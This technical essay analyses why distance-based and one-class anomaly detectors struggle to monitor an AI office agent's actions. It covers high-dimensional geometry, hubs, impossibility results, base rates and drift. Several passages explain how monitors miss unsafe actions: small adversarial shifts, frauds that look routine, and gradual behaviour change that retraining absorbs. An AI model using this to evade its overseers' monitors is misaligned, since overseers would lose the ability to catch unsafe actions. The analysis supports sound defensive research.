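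A developer can learn a direction from recorded harms, as ProjGuard's developers did, but a novel harm may lie in a different direction, which nobody knows in advance. Checking each of the 1,024 numbers separately partly solves this. To keep the total false alarm rate at 1%, the monitor must raise each number's threshold to about 4.4. If a harm shifts only one number by 5, the monitor then catches about 72% of unsafe actions. But if the same total shift is spread evenly across all the numbers, each moves by only 0.16, and the monitor catches just over 1%. A list of directions, like a rule list, can therefore miss harms that don't match any of its entries.

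### When the nearest and farthest points are almost equally far

The best-known theorem on this problem comes from Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* Let $D$ be the distance from a new point to a randomly chosen data point, and let $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ be the distances to the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of data points. If, for some positive number $p$,

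$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{D^p}{E[D^p]}\right) = 0$$

then, for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\lim_{d\to\infty} P\big[D_{\max} \le (1+\varepsilon)\,D_{\min}\big] = 1$$

The condition concerns relative variance, which measures how much distances vary compared with their average size. The proof uses the fact that a quantity gets ever closer to 1 if its average is 1 and its variance shrinks to zero. This applies to the scaled distance $D^p/E[D^p]$ for each data point. Since the number of points is fixed, it also applies to the smallest and largest of these distances, so their ratio approaches 1.

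The Gaussian cloud meets the condition because the squared distance between two safe actions has a mean of $2d$ and a variance of $8d$. The relative variance is therefore $8d/(2d)^2 = 2/d$, which approaches zero as $d$ grows. With 10,000 safe examples and 1,024 dimensions, a new safe action is about 42 units from its nearest neighbour and about 49 from its farthest.

Distances can become alike even when the dimensions aren't independent, and Beyer and colleagues give an example in which every dimension correlates with every other. They also simulated a million points spread evenly through a cube. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, this ratio was a million times smaller, and in 20 dimensions the farthest point was four times as far away as the nearest.

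Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001) show in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* that, for evenly spread data, relative contrast shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Relative contrast is $(D_{\max} - D_{\min})/D_{\min}$, where $D_{\max}$ and $D_{\min}$ are the distances from a reference point to the farthest and nearest data points. Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences instead of their squares, keeps more contrast than Euclidean distance. In trials with ten random points, it had the higher contrast 85% of the time in two dimensions and 98% of the time in 100.

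But higher contrast doesn't always make a better monitor. In the Gaussian cloud, Manhattan distance from the centre varies slightly more, relative to its average, than Euclidean distance does. If the harm affects only one of the 1,024 numbers, though, a monitor based on Manhattan distance catches under 2% of unsafe actions, about half as many as one based on Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance does better here because it squares each deviation, which gives more weight to a single large one.

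### The converse

Beyer and colleagues proved that distances become alike if their relative variance falls to zero. Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse, that if the nearest and farthest distances become alike, the relative variance must fall to zero. Their proof requires a sample large enough for the true average distance to lie between the smallest and largest distances in the sample. Under that condition, if the relative variance does not fall to zero, distances keep some contrast however many dimensions there are.

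This can happen when many measurements depend on the same underlying factor. Suppose each measurement is

$$x_i = a_i\,y + \delta_i$$

where $y$ is a shared factor, such as the size of an order, $a_i$ is how strongly measurement $i$ responds to it, and $\delta_i$ is independent noise. As the number of measurements grows, the relative variance of squared distance from the origin approaches

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y^2)}{\left(E[y^2] + \dfrac{\sum_i E[\delta_i^2]}{\sum_i a_i^2}\right)^{2}}$$

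If $y$ is a standard Gaussian, every $a_i$ is 1 and every noise term has a variance of 1, this is $2/(1+1)^2 = 0.5$, however many measurements there are. If only one measurement in ten responds to the factor, the value falls to $2/(1+10)^2 \approx 0.017$. It approaches zero if the developer keeps adding measurements that contain only noise. Durrant and Kabán conclude that irrelevant measurements are a key cause of the problem.

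They found the same contrast between real datasets. In one collection of gene measurements from tumours, with 9,857 numbers per sample, at least half of the other samples were within about 1.3 times the distance to each sample's nearest neighbour (1.67 times the squared distance). Distances varied much more in four text collections with between 4,563 and 13,649 dimensions. Some of the difference arises because the gene collection had only 25 samples, so each sample's nearest neighbour was likely to be relatively far away.

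Neither theorem shows whether a monitor can use distance to detect harm. If orders vary greatly in size, so will the distances between payments, but this variation may be unrelated to fraud. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives cases of the reverse, in which relative contrast falls to zero but the nearest neighbour is still very likely to be the right one, because the real differences grow fast enough to outweigh the noise. In the Gaussian cloud, an action shifted by 14 standard deviations is only about 9% farther from the centre than a typical safe action, but the monitor still catches it because safe actions vary in distance by only about 2%.

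### Why most of the volume is near the surface

The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions is proportional to its radius raised to the power $d$, so the outer 5% of the radius contains a share $1 - 0.95^d$ of the volume.

| Dimensions | Share of volume in the outer 5% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

This is true of every ball, whatever data it contains. In a region with many dimensions, a small change to the boundary therefore adds or removes most of the volume. Safe actions in the Gaussian cloud are typically about 32 units from the centre, and the 1% false alarm threshold is at about 33.6. Those extra 1.6 units multiply the enclosed volume by more than $10^{22}$, so the developer has no examples in almost all the space inside the threshold. We can't infer from this how many unsafe actions will fall there, because they don't spread evenly through space.

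Virtually no safe actions lie within 28 units of the centre, because in 1,024 dimensions their distance from it has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. An action that matched the average in every respect would therefore get the lowest possible suspicion score, even though no safe action looks like that. This may partly explain why several distance methods rated AdvBench's harmful prompts as more typical than safe ones. A developer can add a lower threshold that flags actions unusually close to the centre, but this would catch only harms that make an action more average.

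### Hubs

In many dimensions, a few points are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) call these points hubs in *Hubs in Space*. They took 10,000 random points, listed the five nearest neighbours of each, and counted how many lists each point appeared on. The average count has to be five. When the points were drawn from a Gaussian distribution in three dimensions, none appeared on many more than a dozen lists, but in 100 dimensions some appeared on several hundred.

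Hubs tend to be slightly closer to the centre than other points. In 1,024 dimensions, an example two standard deviations closer than average is 30.6 units from the centre instead of 32. Its average distance to other points is 44.3, compared with 45.3 for a typical example. This difference is larger than the standard deviation of the distances from any one point (about 0.9), so the central example appears on more nearest-neighbour lists than most others do. Radovanović and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian clouds, this advantage grows with the number of dimensions once that number is large enough. They found the same pattern in simulations of many other clouds with a single centre.

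If the safe examples include a fraudulent payment by mistake and that payment is a hub, it will be one of the nearest neighbours of many new payments and could make some frauds look safe to the monitor. The opposite of a hub is an example so far from everything that it is on few or no lists of nearest neighbours. New safe actions in such places will cause false alarms. A developer can avoid hubs by having the monitor count the examples within a fixed distance instead of taking a fixed number of neighbours, but actions far from everything would still look suspicious.

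Real data also contain hubs. Across 50 datasets, the number of dimensions had a correlation of 0.62 with how unevenly the points appeared on each other's nearest-neighbor lists. The correlation was 0.80 for intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many numbers would be enough to describe the data. One collection of handwritten digits has 216 measurements per digit but an intrinsic dimension of about 8.5. The relations between these measurements had limited this unevenness. When Radovanović and colleagues destroyed those relations by shuffling each measurement separately among the digits, the skewness of the counts rose from 0.8 to 5.5.

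### How many safe examples a boundary needs

In 1980, Luc Devroye and Gary Wise analysed a simple way to learn an allowed region. The developer draws a ball of radius $r$ around every safe example, and the monitor flags any new case outside all the balls. They proved that the learned region approaches the true one as the number of examples $n$ grows, as long as $r$ shrinks to zero slowly enough that

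$$n\,r^d \to \infty$$

The number of examples that fall within one ball is roughly proportional to $n r^d$. To halve $r$ without reducing that number, the developer needs $2^d$ times as many examples. That is four times as many in two dimensions, 1,024 times in ten, and about $10^{308}$ times in 1,024.

Later results do not remove this problem. In 2004, Antonio Cuevas and Alberto Rodríguez-Casal showed that the error of such a boundary, measured by its largest gap from the true one, shrinks at a rate of about $(\log n / n)^{1/d}$. Rodríguez-Casal later proved a faster rate for regions with smooth boundaries, with an exponent of $2/(d+1)$ instead of $1/d$. At that rate, ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes about 45 times as many examples in ten dimensions and about $10^{154}$ times as many in 1,024.

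Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, face a similar limit. According to *A New Look at Nearest Neighbours* (2016), the number of examples they need generally grows exponentially with the dimension when the only assumption is that each label's probability changes smoothly. If the data lie in a much smaller subspace, the number depends on that subspace's size instead.

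These rates apply when the developer assumes almost nothing about the region's shape. If the safe actions form a Gaussian cloud, the developer only has to estimate its average and covariance matrix. In 1,024 dimensions, the matrix contains 524,800 separate numbers, which is a lot to estimate but feasible. But the assumed shape may be wrong in places where there are no examples to reveal the error.

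### Errors close to most points

Even a very accurate monitor can have errors close to most of the cases it judges correctly. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied this with artificial data on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a neural network on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point was on, then tested it on 20 million more and found no errors.

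Next, they searched for errors on purpose. They started from a random point on the inner sphere and moved it along the sphere in small steps, each time in the direction that most increased the network's error. They reached a misclassified point after an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart. Random testing almost never finds these errors because they occupy so little of the sphere, but an attacker can find them.

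They also proved that this is partly a matter of geometry. If a classifier is correct on a share $p$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, where $p$ is at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. The best arrangement puts all the errors in one cap at the end of the sphere. But in many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, so a cap that covers even 1% has to reach almost that far.

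With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is $2.33/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.10$. To double that distance, the classifier would have to reduce its error rate to about one in 600,000. The limit holds for every classifier, so a different network design can't avoid it.

A similar theorem applies to Gaussian clouds. Suppose unsafe actions form a standard Gaussian cloud and a monitor misses 1% of them. Then at least half of all unsafe actions lie within 2.33 units of one that the monitor misses, however its errors are arranged. By comparison, two random unsafe actions in 1,024 dimensions are about 45 units apart. An attacker who could freely adjust the numbers in the embedding would often need only a small change. In practice, an attacker changes words or payment details. These edits may be unable to change the embedding as required, and the edited action must still do what the attacker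 wants.

Gilmer and colleagues used artificial data because they could prove things about it, and they leave open how far the result extends to real datasets. The bound also applies only when the network makes errors. The researchers trained a simpler network that matched the shape of the problem, and it learned to separate the spheres perfectly with unlimited data. With a million examples, it made no errors in random tests, but 325 of the 500 quantities that determined its boundary were wrong. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that separates the same two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack.

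More recent papers disagree about how much of real classifiers' vulnerability comes from this geometry. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that nearby errors are inevitable when data are spread out in certain ways, and a proof that they are avoidable when each class is concentrated in a small enough part of the space. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, argues that the sphere result alone probably does not explain practical cases, because images do not lie evenly on a sphere. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes the vulnerability to the model, arguing that the set of inputs a model assigns to one concept has far too many dimensions.

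### Fewer effective dimensions

Only the result about a ball's volume holds regardless of the data. The other theorems have conditions that real data may not meet.

| Result | Where it is a theorem | What depends on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Distances become alike | Relative variance falls to zero | Whether measurements share common factors |
| Central points gain an advantage as neighbours | Gaussian clouds with enough dimensions | How uneven the neighbour lists become |
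| A boundary needs exponentially many examples | Regions of unknown shape that fill every dimension | How many dimensions the safe examples occupy |
| Most points lie near an error | Evenly covered spheres and some other spread-out data | Whether the classes are concentrated in small areas |

The main reply to all of them is that real data usually occupy far fewer dimensions than the number of measurements suggests. Beyer and colleagues acknowledged this. When they generated points on a plane and described each with up to 100 numbers, distances behaved as they do in two dimensions. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate on data with many dimensions, whereas they would do no better than guessing if distances concentrated completely. The reduction in dimensions varies greatly between datasets.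 In Radovanović and colleagues' collection, a set of ovarian cancer data with 15,154 measurements has an intrinsic dimension of about 10, while a set of newsgroup posts with 7,827 measurements has an intrinsic dimension of over 3,000.

A developer can use this structure by projecting the data, which means keeping only a few directions. If the developer reduced the Gaussian cloud to ten directions that included the harmful one, coverage would rise from 4% to 87%. But the developer has to choose the directions without knowing the harm. A common choice is to keep those in which safe examples vary most, and this can discard the direction that would reveal the harm. The six payments to Harrow Paper vary most along the line where boxes and cost rise together. The average payment is at (5, 5) and the overcharge is at (3, 7), so projection onto this line puts the overcharge exactly on the average,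 and the monitor would treat it as the most normal payment possible.

Mahalanobis distance uses covariance scaling, which keeps every direction but measures each relative to its normal variation. Suppose ten of the 1,024 directions have a hundred times the standard deviation of the rest, because emails differ in length and subject. The standard deviation of the squared distance would rise from 45 to about 45,000, and a shift that adds 25 to the squared distance would have no visible effect. Scaling brings the standard deviation back to 45, which may be why Mahalanobis distance did much better than Euclidean distance in one of T3's comparisons. But it raises coverage only to the original 4%, because that is the coverage for the standard cloud, where all directions already vary equally.

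Scaling helps most when a harmful action breaks a pattern that all safe actions follow closely, such as the price per box in the Harrow Paper example. If safe actions have a standard deviation of only 0.1 in the harmful direction, a shift of 5 units is 50 standard deviations. This adds 2,500 to the scaled squared distance, and the monitor catches virtually every such action. The developer needs plenty of data to measure these small variations. With fewer than 1,025 examples, the ordinary estimate of the covariance matrix for 1,024 numbers can't be inverted, so Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

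The remaining option is to use a better embedding. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues, 2020) notes that practitioners often apply nearest-neighbour methods to the output of a pre-trained network instead of to raw data. If a new embedding placed harmful actions 14 standard deviations from the centre instead of 5, coverage would rise from 4% to about 95% with the same number of dimensions. However, a network learns to represent differences that were useful in its training, so fraud that differs from honest work in other ways may produce only a small shift.

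### Measurements on language-model embeddings

*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) tested whether these problems occur inside large language models. Comparing the models' internal representations with each other generally produced hubs that were an artefact of high dimension, and the paper recommends correcting for them before using such comparisons. To the researchers' surprise, distances did not become alike in every case. A monitor built on these representations could therefore suffer from hubs even if its distances pass a test for contrast.

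They found a different kind of hub when they used the model's own probabilities to compare a text with the words that might come next. These hubs were common words that were often reasonable guesses. A safe example that appears on many lists may also be there for a good reason, such as being a routine payment, so removing every hub could discard useful information.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) reports more pessimistic results from artificial data. Lopez Fune generated 500 points at a time from seven distributions, with up to 10,000 dimensions. As dimensions increased, contrast fell, hubs became more extreme, and small disturbances more often changed which point was nearest. After he standardised the data, cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings, behaved almost identically for all seven distributions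 above about 100 dimensions, far fewer than the 768 to 3,072 that commercial embeddings typically have.

However, Lopez Fune's points had independent coordinates, the case where theory predicts the most trouble. Real embeddings have related coordinates, so his results show what could happen if those relationships were absent or irrelevant to the task. He recommends reducing dimensions, correcting for dominant directions, and combining similarity with other signals such as matching words.

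Neither paper measured embeddings of agent actions. A firm can measure contrast and hubs in its own records before it relies on distance, and Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling distances for this purpose. Poor results would be a reason to change the embedding or the distance measure. Good results would show that safe actions differ measurably from each other. The firm would still need examples of unsafe actions of kinds left out of development to estimate how far a new kind of unsafe action would lie from safe ones.

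## Why unusual is not the same as unsafe

Even if a monitor could measure exactly how unusual each action was, it would still make mistakes, because some unsafe actions are ordinary and some safe actions are new.

| | Ordinary for the office agent | New for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Paying Harrow Paper £480 for paper that arrived | Paying a removal company when the firm moves office |
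| Unsafe | Paying Harrow Paper £480 for paper that never arrived | Emailing the salary file to a stranger |

A perfect detector of unusual actions would pass both payments to Harrow Paper and flag both the payment to the removal company and the salary email. A better measure of distance would not help, because the two payments to Harrow Paper are identical and the payment to the removal company is unlike anything the agent has done before.

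This limits what such a detector can achieve. If 70% of unsafe actions and 2% of safe ones are unusual, a perfect detector of unusual actions has 70% coverage and a 2% false alarm rate. The firm can change these figures by recording more facts, such as whether a delivery arrived.

Machine-learning researchers call the general task out-of-distribution detection. A detector learns from examples of one kind of data and must recognise anything from elsewhere. Ganguly and colleagues, who built the text monitor T3, describe adversarial prompts as out-of-distribution "by definition", because they must deviate from natural language to work. That is true of some attacks, such as those that add strings of apparently random characters, but not of a polite email asking the agent to update a supplier's bank details. T3 also did little better than guessing when separating XSTest's safe questions from similarly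 worded unsafe ones.

### The assumption inside a one-class detector

An algorithm that learns only from safe examples still assumes something about unsafe ones. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) makes this assumption explicit. Let $h(x)$ be the density of safe cases at $x$ relative to a reference distribution $\mu$. The detector flags $x$ if $h(x)$ is at or below a threshold $\rho$.

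Now suppose a developer invents anomalies by picking points at random from $\mu$, and mixes $\rho$ of them with every safe example. The chance that a case at $x$ is one of the safe examples is then

$$\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+\rho}$$

This is above one half exactly when $h(x) > \rho$. The detector therefore classifies cases the same way as the best possible classifier for separating safe cases from anomalies drawn from $\mu$. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly treat $\mu$ as uniform, as if anomalies were equally likely everywhere.

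The meaning of "equally likely everywhere" depends on the units. Suppose 40% of the agent's payments are between £10 and £20 and another 40% are between £1,000 and £2,000. In pounds, the lower range contains 4% of payments per pound and the upper range 0.04%, so the detector rates a payment of £1,500 as far more suspicious than one of £15. If the developer records the logarithm of each amount instead, each range covers one doubling, and the detector rates the two payments as about equally suspicious. The developer can't tell from the safe payments which scale is better, because that depends on the amounts that thieves choose.

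### Why no score is best against every unknown

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a perfect model of normal data makes a worse detector than an absurd one. For the office agent, suppose each bill's price is measured in standard deviations from the usual price. Honest bills follow a bell curve around zero, and overcharges follow the same curve around +2. One monitor uses a correct model of honest bills, so it flags prices far from zero in either direction. Another uses a model that places the average honest bill impossibly low, so it flags only high prices. The last column adds a different fraud, cheap counterfeit goods with prices around −2.

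| What the monitor finds suspicious | AUROC for overcharges | AUROC for cheap counterfeits |
|---|---|---|
| Any unusual price | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| High prices only | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The monitor with the wrong model does better against overcharges but almost as badly as possible against counterfeits. For any one kind of fraud, the best score is a bill's probability under that fraud divided by its probability among honest bills. This ratio is different for each kind of fraud, so no single score is best against all of them.

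*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for almost any score a detector can calculate from a single case, there is some other source of cases that the detector can tell from normal ones no better than by guessing. This holds even if the detector has a perfect model of normal data.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose the office agent normally takes four actions equally often. The monitor gives a suspicion score of 1 to paying a paper bill and to paying a cleaning bill, and a score of 2 to editing an invoice and to emailing the accountant. A faulty agent pays paper bills half the time and emails the accountant the other half. Its behaviour has changed, but half its scores are still 1 and half are still 2. Whatever threshold the firm picks, the monitor flags the same share of the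 faulty agent's actions as of the normal agent's, so the monitor's coverage equals its false alarm rate.

The general proof also keeps the frequency of every score but changes which cases produce it. This is possible whenever different cases share a score, and a monitor that reduces a thousand numbers to one gives many different actions the same score.

The theorem doesn't show that these undetectable sources are dangerous, or that anyone will encounter them. In the example, the faulty agent takes only actions that the normal agent also takes. The theorem does imply that nobody can promise a detection rate without stating which unknowns the detector has to catch. It covers only detectors that judge one case at a time. A monitor with a week of the faulty agent's records could detect that the cleaning bills had stopped.

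This is why a proof in the T3 paper doesn't contradict the theorem. Ganguly and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, one of T3's features has a different average for harmful texts than for safe ones whenever the two distributions differ. But that feature depends on a batch of new texts, and the proof assumes that they all come from the harmful source, so it doesn't cover a payment judged on its own.

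### When detection can be learned

Zhang and colleagues' theorem rules out a detector that works against everything, but detection might still be learnable for a narrower range of unknowns. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 paper on when detection is learnable. They call detection learnable for a class of situations if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as it receives more normal examples, at a rate that holds for every situation in the class.

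If the class includes every situation, no algorithm can do this. One obstacle is overlap between known and unknown data. An honest email and a fraudulent one may ask for a change of bank details in the same words. Whether it is better to flag that wording depends on what share of those emails comes from thieves, which safe examples can't show. Zhang and colleagues add that where known and unknown data overlap, even a detector with an exact model of the safe data must sometimes be wrong.

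Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, detection is then learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, a large enough set of safe examples will include every safe action that occurs with any regularity, and the monitor can flag the rest. For example, the office agent chooses a supplier from a register of about forty entries. Its emails are also finite in number if they have a maximum length, but no firm could collect more than a tiny fraction of the acceptable ones.

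Their results are more encouraging for images that clearly differ from the known ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and that different situations need different detectors.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by using a weaker definition of learnability. It lets the number of examples needed vary from one situation to another, rather than requiring one number to be enough for every situation in the class. Several of the impossible cases then become learnable. But a firm may not know how many examples its own situation requires, so it can't tell when it has collected enough.

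### Models that preferred foreign images

In 1994, Christopher Bishop suggested that a system could estimate the probability density of its training data and refuse to judge any input where that density was low. By the late 2010s, generative models could estimate densities for images, and many researchers expected Bishop's idea to work with these models.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that it failed badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on new photographs from that collection and on photographs of house numbers. The model's score is in bits per dimension, where lower means a higher density.

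| Trained on | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Each colour image has 3,072 numbers, so the gap between animals and house numbers comes to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model gave a picture of a house number roughly $2^{3300}$ times the likelihood of a new picture of the kind it was trained on. A detector that flagged unlikely images would have flagged the animals first. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and stopping Glow's training early did not prevent it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate animals and vehicles as more likely than house numbers.

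Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to how much the images vary. For example, suppose that in the Gaussian cloud with 1,024 numbers per action, a foreign group of actions has the same average as the safe ones but half the standard deviation in every number. The squared distance from the centre then averages 256 for foreign actions and 1,024 for safe ones. Density falls with distance from the centre, so virtually every foreign action gets a higher density than any safe one.

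But 256 is also 17 standard deviations below the normal squared distance, so a monitor that flagged unusually high densities as well as low ones would easily catch the foreign group. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes a test of this kind. The test succeeded in many of the difficult cases, but for the same two collections of images, its results varied drastically from one generative model to another.

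Zhang and colleagues reject the explanation behind this test because they find one of its implications implausible, namely that a house number really is among the likeliest pictures of animals and vehicles but never turns up. They think the models estimated the densities wrongly, and they show that a model can make this mistake even if it generates good images and fits new examples well. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* describes one way this could happen. Models like Glow mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which has little to do with what a picture shows.

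If Zhang and colleagues are right, better models could eventually fix the problem. For now, a firm can't rely on the usual test of a model, how well it fits safe records kept out of training, because Glow passed that test despite having the problem.

Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend a different remedy, the likelihood ratio. It divides an input's density under the model of normal data by its density under a second model of the alternatives. They consider this a principled method, not merely a patch. The developer must also state an assumption about the unknown by choosing the second model, whereas a density threshold hides that assumption in the choice of units.

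### The "wrong questions" argument

Many image detectors reuse a network trained to sort images into known classes, rather than estimating density. They flag an image if its internal representation is far from those of the training images or if the network has low confidence in its choice of class. Li and colleagues argue that neither test determines whether an image came from a different source than the training images. A network that has learned only to distinguish cats from dogs may classify an aeroplane as a cat with high confidence, because its training didn't require it to represent what makes an aeroplane different from either.

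A network trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested on dogs shows the problem with distance. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The network had never needed to tell a dog from a cat, so its representations of the two overlapped.

Even when a representation contains the difference that matters, the detector has to find it among many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they used examples of the foreign images to choose which directions to keep and how many, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign collection made detection worse on others.

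The firm's choice of scaling has the same difficulty. Li and colleagues modelled ImageNet representations with one Gaussian cloud per class, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with that of a sphere. As they did, the model fitted familiar images less well, but detection improved. In one of T3's tests, however, using the measured covariance helped.

Detectors based on uncertainty fail for a different reason. A familiar photograph is hard to classify if it shows several objects, and these detectors separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images missed over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

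A similar test on language used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its detectors missed more than nine in ten examples from two other collections. One of those, SNLI, has the same task and the same three possible answers, so a model could reasonably handle its sentences instead of flagging them. Missing these examples is a failure if the user wants to detect new data, but may not be if the user only wants to avoid wrong answers. The distinction between unusual and unsafe actions is similar.

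Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- They gave a network an extra class for unknown objects and filled it with cups and skyscrapers, while the known classes were keyboards and porcupines. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters or mice.
- They trained a network to be unsure about a varied set of foreign images. This improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but it reduced the network's accuracy by over ten percentage points on altered versions of familiar images.
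- They measured uncertainty about the network's own weights. As the network received more training data, this uncertainty shrank and detection got worse, although foreign images were no less common.
- They tried larger networks with more training data. These did better, but progress on the hardest test was slow, and part of the error remained even for a network trained on images from across the internet.

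The experiment with cups and skyscrapers is the most relevant to agents because a firm that adds recorded frauds to its training data faces the same limit.

Li and colleagues go too far when they call part of the error "irreducible" because even a classifier trained on both familiar and foreign images could not remove it. That classifier could draw only a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more of the images. Their main experiments also use networks trained to classify, while T3 uses general-purpose text encoders, which probably represent many more differences. Choosing the right directions is difficult with both. Li and colleagues accept that broad pre-training generally helps, and their evidence is compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that clearly different images can be detectable. Their evidence is strongest against the idea that this approach can catch unsafe actions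 that closely resemble safe ones.

### When almost every alarm is false

A monitor can rank actions well and still be useless if unsafe actions are rare enough. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that an intrusion detector's performance is limited more by its false alarm rate than by the share of intrusions it catches. A later version, Axelsson (2000), gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. A person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because almost everyone who takes the test is healthy.

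If $p$ is the share of actions that are unsafe, $c$ the coverage and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{c\,p}{c\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose one action in 100,000 is unsafe, and the monitor has 95% coverage and a 1% false alarm rate. In ten million actions there are 100 unsafe ones, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags about 100,000 safe actions, so roughly one alarm in 1,000 is real. Perfect coverage would add only five real alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one safe action in 100,000.

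| Unsafe actions | Real alarms, with 95% coverage and 1% false alarms | False alarm rate at which half the alarms are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |

An office agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would trigger ten false alarms a day and take one unsafe action every hundred days. Staff would dismiss about a thousand false alarms before each real one. The firm would also struggle to confirm that a monitor's false alarm rate was as low as one in 100,000. To be 95% confident, it would need about 300,000 safe actions without an alarm, which would take this agent ten months.

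Nobody has measured how often agents act unsafely in ordinary offices, and the rate would rise sharply during an attack. AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on this rate, so a firm has to use its own estimate of it to calculate what share of flagged actions are unsafe.

### Lessons from network security

By 2010, researchers had studied anomaly detection for computer networks for more than twenty years, but few organisations used it. Most relied on tools that recognised known attacks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had succeeded in fields such as product recommendation but not in this one.

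Part of Sommer and Paxson's answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. Errors also do more harm in security than in most other uses. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but each false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. They also list the diversity of network traffic, the difficulty of evaluating detectors, and adversaries who try to evade them.

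They used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between finding something abnormal and explaining what it means for the people who run the network. The office agent's owner might get an alert that an edit was 3.1 units from the nearest safe example, but would still have to work out whether the edit was a fraud, a typing error or a new kind of form.

Sommer and Paxson still thought anomaly detection could work. They advised developers to give each detector a narrow task, to classify known kinds of activity where possible instead of searching for outliers, and to learn what each detector can and can't find and why.

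### When the agent's normal behaviour changes

A one-class detector compares an agent's new actions with past ones, so it can go wrong when the agent's tasks or its underlying model change. If the firm moves office, the agent may have to cancel an electricity contract, pay removal costs and change the firm's address on dozens of accounts within a week. These actions are safe, but nearly all of them are outside the learned region.

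Changing the model can cause the same trouble even when the task stays the same, because a new model may word its emails differently or call its tools in another order. In the Gaussian cloud with 1,024 numbers, suppose the new model shifts each number by a fifth of its normal standard deviation, which is too little for anyone to notice in any single number. The average squared distance still rises by 41, and a monitor set to a false alarm rate of 1% now flags about 8% of safe actions.

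A routine action can also become dangerous when circumstances change. If the firm stops buying from Harrow Paper, someone should check any later payment to that supplier, but the payment would still be well inside the learned region.

The firm can retrain the monitor on recent behaviour to reduce false alarms again. But recent records may contain undiscovered fraud, and a patient attacker could change the agent's behaviour so gradually that each retraining makes the next step look normal. Retraining less often gives the attacker fewer chances but leaves staff with more false alarms.

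Li and colleagues point out that users usually want an image system to handle photographs from a different hospital, not reject them, and that engineers design networks to ignore such differences. A firm likewise wants its agent to adapt when the office moves, and a monitor that flags every change works against that aim.

### A guarantee and its price

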